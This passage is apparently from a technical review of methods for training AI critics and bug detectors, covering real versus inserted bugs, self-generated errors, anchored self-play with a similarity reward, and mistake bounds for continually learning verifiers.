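| Inserted bugs, then real ones | 64.8 | 13.7 | 52.3 | 44.0 |

The order matters because inserted bugs outnumber real ones, by about 235 to 1 for misused variables, so they dominate when the two are mixed. When trained on real bugs alone, the detector had too few examples to learn to find misused variables, and it flagged nothing.

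The second phase reduced recall as well as false alarms. The final detector found only 46 of the 336 misused variables, down from 119 with inserted bugs alone, but it raised 25 false alarms instead of more than 3,000. Part of the difference comes from a higher threshold for raising an alarm. But average precision, which takes all thresholds into account, was three to four times as high as with inserted bugs alone or with the mixture. He and colleagues also ran the detector on public projects not used in its training. They checked 100 of its warnings about variables and found that 50 were bugs, 10 were lesser problems with the code and 40 were false alarms.

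In a comparison directly relevant to self-play, He and colleagues trained a graph neural network first on bugs from BugLab's trained selector and then on real bugs. Its recall for wrong operators was 32.2%, compared with 11.8% when the first phase used random bugs, and its precision was also higher. Adversarial training can therefore prepare a network well for real errors. It did not help with misused variables, where the same network found only two of the 336 bugs.

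A very small set of real bugs may do harm. As He and colleagues added real bugs to the second phase, recall fell at first and began to recover only at roughly 100 to 300 bugs.

### Training on the current model's own mistakes

A critic that will mainly check one model can train on the mistakes that model makes when trying to answer correctly. Singh and colleagues did this with V1, their model that both writes and judges programs. At each training step, V1 judges the programs it wrote in that step, so the errors it learns from change as the model changes.

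To test whether this mattered, they trained another version to judge programs that the original model had written before training. The version that judged current programs did better on all three programming benchmarks. The benchmarks measured how often the model picked out a correct program, so they don't show how much recall improved or for which errors.

This method removes the problem of realism for the model in question, but it has other drawbacks. Every program needs reliable tests. V1 also used half of its eight attempts per problem for judging instead of writing. As the model improves, it produces fewer errors. If it gets 95% of its programs right, 400 attempts yield only 20 wrong ones. The method also doesn't search for the errors that the critic is worst at catching.

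### Anchored self-play

Anchoring keeps the adversarial generator but ties training to a set of natural errors. Choi and colleagues developed anchored self-play to counter the drift they had seen in code repair. For the anchor, they collected 900 reference bugs, split equally among the four kinds of source in BugSourceBench, and took them from tasks that were not in the test.

The first is a reward for similarity. For every valid bug, a separate model converts the change from the correct program into a list of numbers. The system compares this list with those of the reference bugs, averages the similarity to the five closest, and converts the result to a score s between 0 and 1. It also keeps a running baseline B, which it updates after each batch:

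new B = 0.99 × old B + 0.01 × (average s in the batch)

The generator's reward is then

reward = difficulty reward + 0.2 × clip(s − B)

The difficulty reward is the same as in ordinary self-play, and "clip" limits the extra term to a fixed range. Subtracting B keeps that term near zero on average, even if all the bugs' scores rise or fall together.

Suppose B is 0.60, and the generator writes four bugs for one task that all earn the full difficulty reward of 1. Their similarity scores are 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. If the limit doesn't apply, their rewards are 1.04, 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98. Training subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, so these small differences give the most similar bug an advantage above +1 and the least similar one an advantage below −1. Similarity therefore determines the advantages when the bugs are equally suitable in difficulty. It has little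 influence when some of the four are invalid, because an invalid bug earns −1.

The second use of the reference bugs is mixing, in which a reference bug replaces the generated one in some rounds and only the fixer learns from it. When the researchers updated the generator in these rounds too, the average repair rate fell from 36.1% to 33.6%.

| Training | Average share of bugs repaired |
|---|---|
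| Self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play with mixing | 29.5% |
| Self-play with the similarity reward | 30.9% |
| Self-play with both | 36.1% |

On the benchmark's 508 bugs, mixing alone added about two repairs and the similarity reward alone added about nine, but using both added 36. Choi and colleagues think the two methods correct different faults. The similarity reward changes what the generator writes, while mixing continues to train the fixer on realistic bugs.

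Access to the reference bugs alone does not explain the gain, because the model with a frozen generator also had them and repaired only 27.9%. A model that only learned to imitate correct repairs averaged about 21%, worse than no training. Anchored self-play was also more consistent than ordinary self-play. In the separate comparison where ordinary self-play scored only 20.9%, anchored self-play scored 35.5% with shared weights and 34.8% with separate ones. It also raised the average from 21.6% to 30.5% when the starting model was DeepSeek-Coder.

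As few as 50 reference bugs improved the results. Larger sets helped more, mainly with bugs from language models. The choice of reference bugs also affected which repairs improved.

| Source of the reference bugs | Human | Human-edited | Qwen | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary self-play) | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Human only | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
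| Language models only | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 34.5 |
| All four sources | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

The paper appears to swap the averages in the second and third rows, so the averages given here come from the four columns. Human reference bugs gave the best result on human bugs, but they beat the full set by only about three bugs in 127. On language models' bugs, the full set did better than a set drawn only from language models, so variety seems to help beyond matching the target.

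The main test used bugs from the same four sources as the reference bugs, so it shows that anchoring works for errors from those sources. On DebugBench, which came from elsewhere, anchored self-play repaired 60.3% of the 1,340 bugs and ordinary self-play repaired 58.7%, a difference of 1.6 points, or about 21 bugs. When the training also used problems from DebugBench, the difference grew to 7.6 points. Most of the benefit is therefore likely to be on errors like those in the reference set.

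The similarity reward compares each bug only with the reference bugs closest to it, so a generator could earn the full reward by imitating one common kind and ignoring the rest. Choi and colleagues trained a fixer, so anchoring may help a critic less.

### Guarantees for a verifier that keeps learning

All these remedies change the errors that a critic trains on. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues instead ask how many mistakes a verifier must make if it keeps learning while the generator shifts arbitrarily.

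In each round, the verifier receives a problem and a solution, then either identifies the first wrong step or accepts the whole solution. An expert then reveals the true answer. The theory assumes that one of the candidate verifiers is perfect and that the learner can discard any candidate that disagrees with the expert.

If the learner follows the majority of the remaining candidates, every mistake eliminates at least half of them. With a million candidates, it can make at most 19 mistakes, however long training lasts and however the generator behaves. The bound holds under drift because it does not depend on where the next solution comes from.

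Some of those mistakes may be wrong steps that the verifier accepts. To avoid ever accepting one, it must reject a step whenever any remaining candidate would, and each false alarm may then eliminate only one candidate. Balcan and colleagues calculate how the worst case changes if the verifier may accept a few wrong steps during learning. For a million candidates, their formula gives these limits:

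| Wrong steps that the verifier may accept | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Balcan and colleagues then use such a verifier to improve a weak solver that may respond to its verdicts. A solver with a 50% chance of writing each step correctly will complete a ten-step solution correctly about once in a thousand attempts. If a good verifier checks each step and the solver retries after a rejection, most solutions can succeed. The combined system sometimes answers "I don't know", and its rate of wrong solutions depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong steps.

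This result requires the verifier to learn from the solutions its own decisions lead to, not just from records of an expert's sessions.

Getting the feedback is the hard part in practice. For generated errors, the validity check in self-play can replace the expert, though it is sometimes wrong. For natural errors, someone must find the first wrong step in each solution. Balcan and colleagues show that a complete list of correct solutions can replace the expert if every problem has only a few, which is rarely true of programs or long proofs. Language models also don't work by eliminating candidates from a list, so the limits in the table don't apply to them directly.

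### The shortage of recognised errors

Anchoring methods need natural errors that someone has already recognised. Choi and colleagues could collect such errors because unit tests had exposed them, and He and colleagues could because programmers had found and fixed the bugs. Recognised errors are scarcest in long proofs or large programs that few people can check, which is also where a critic would help most.

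The errors that people recognise are also a biased sample, because they leave out the ones that are hardest to notice. A generator anchored to this sample would learn to write the kinds of errors that reviewers already catch. For example, a reference set built from the reports of ChatGPT's raters would have contained none of the problems that CriticGPT found in answers those raters had marked "flawless". A test set built the same way would also omit these problems, so the critic's measured recall could be high even if it missed them.
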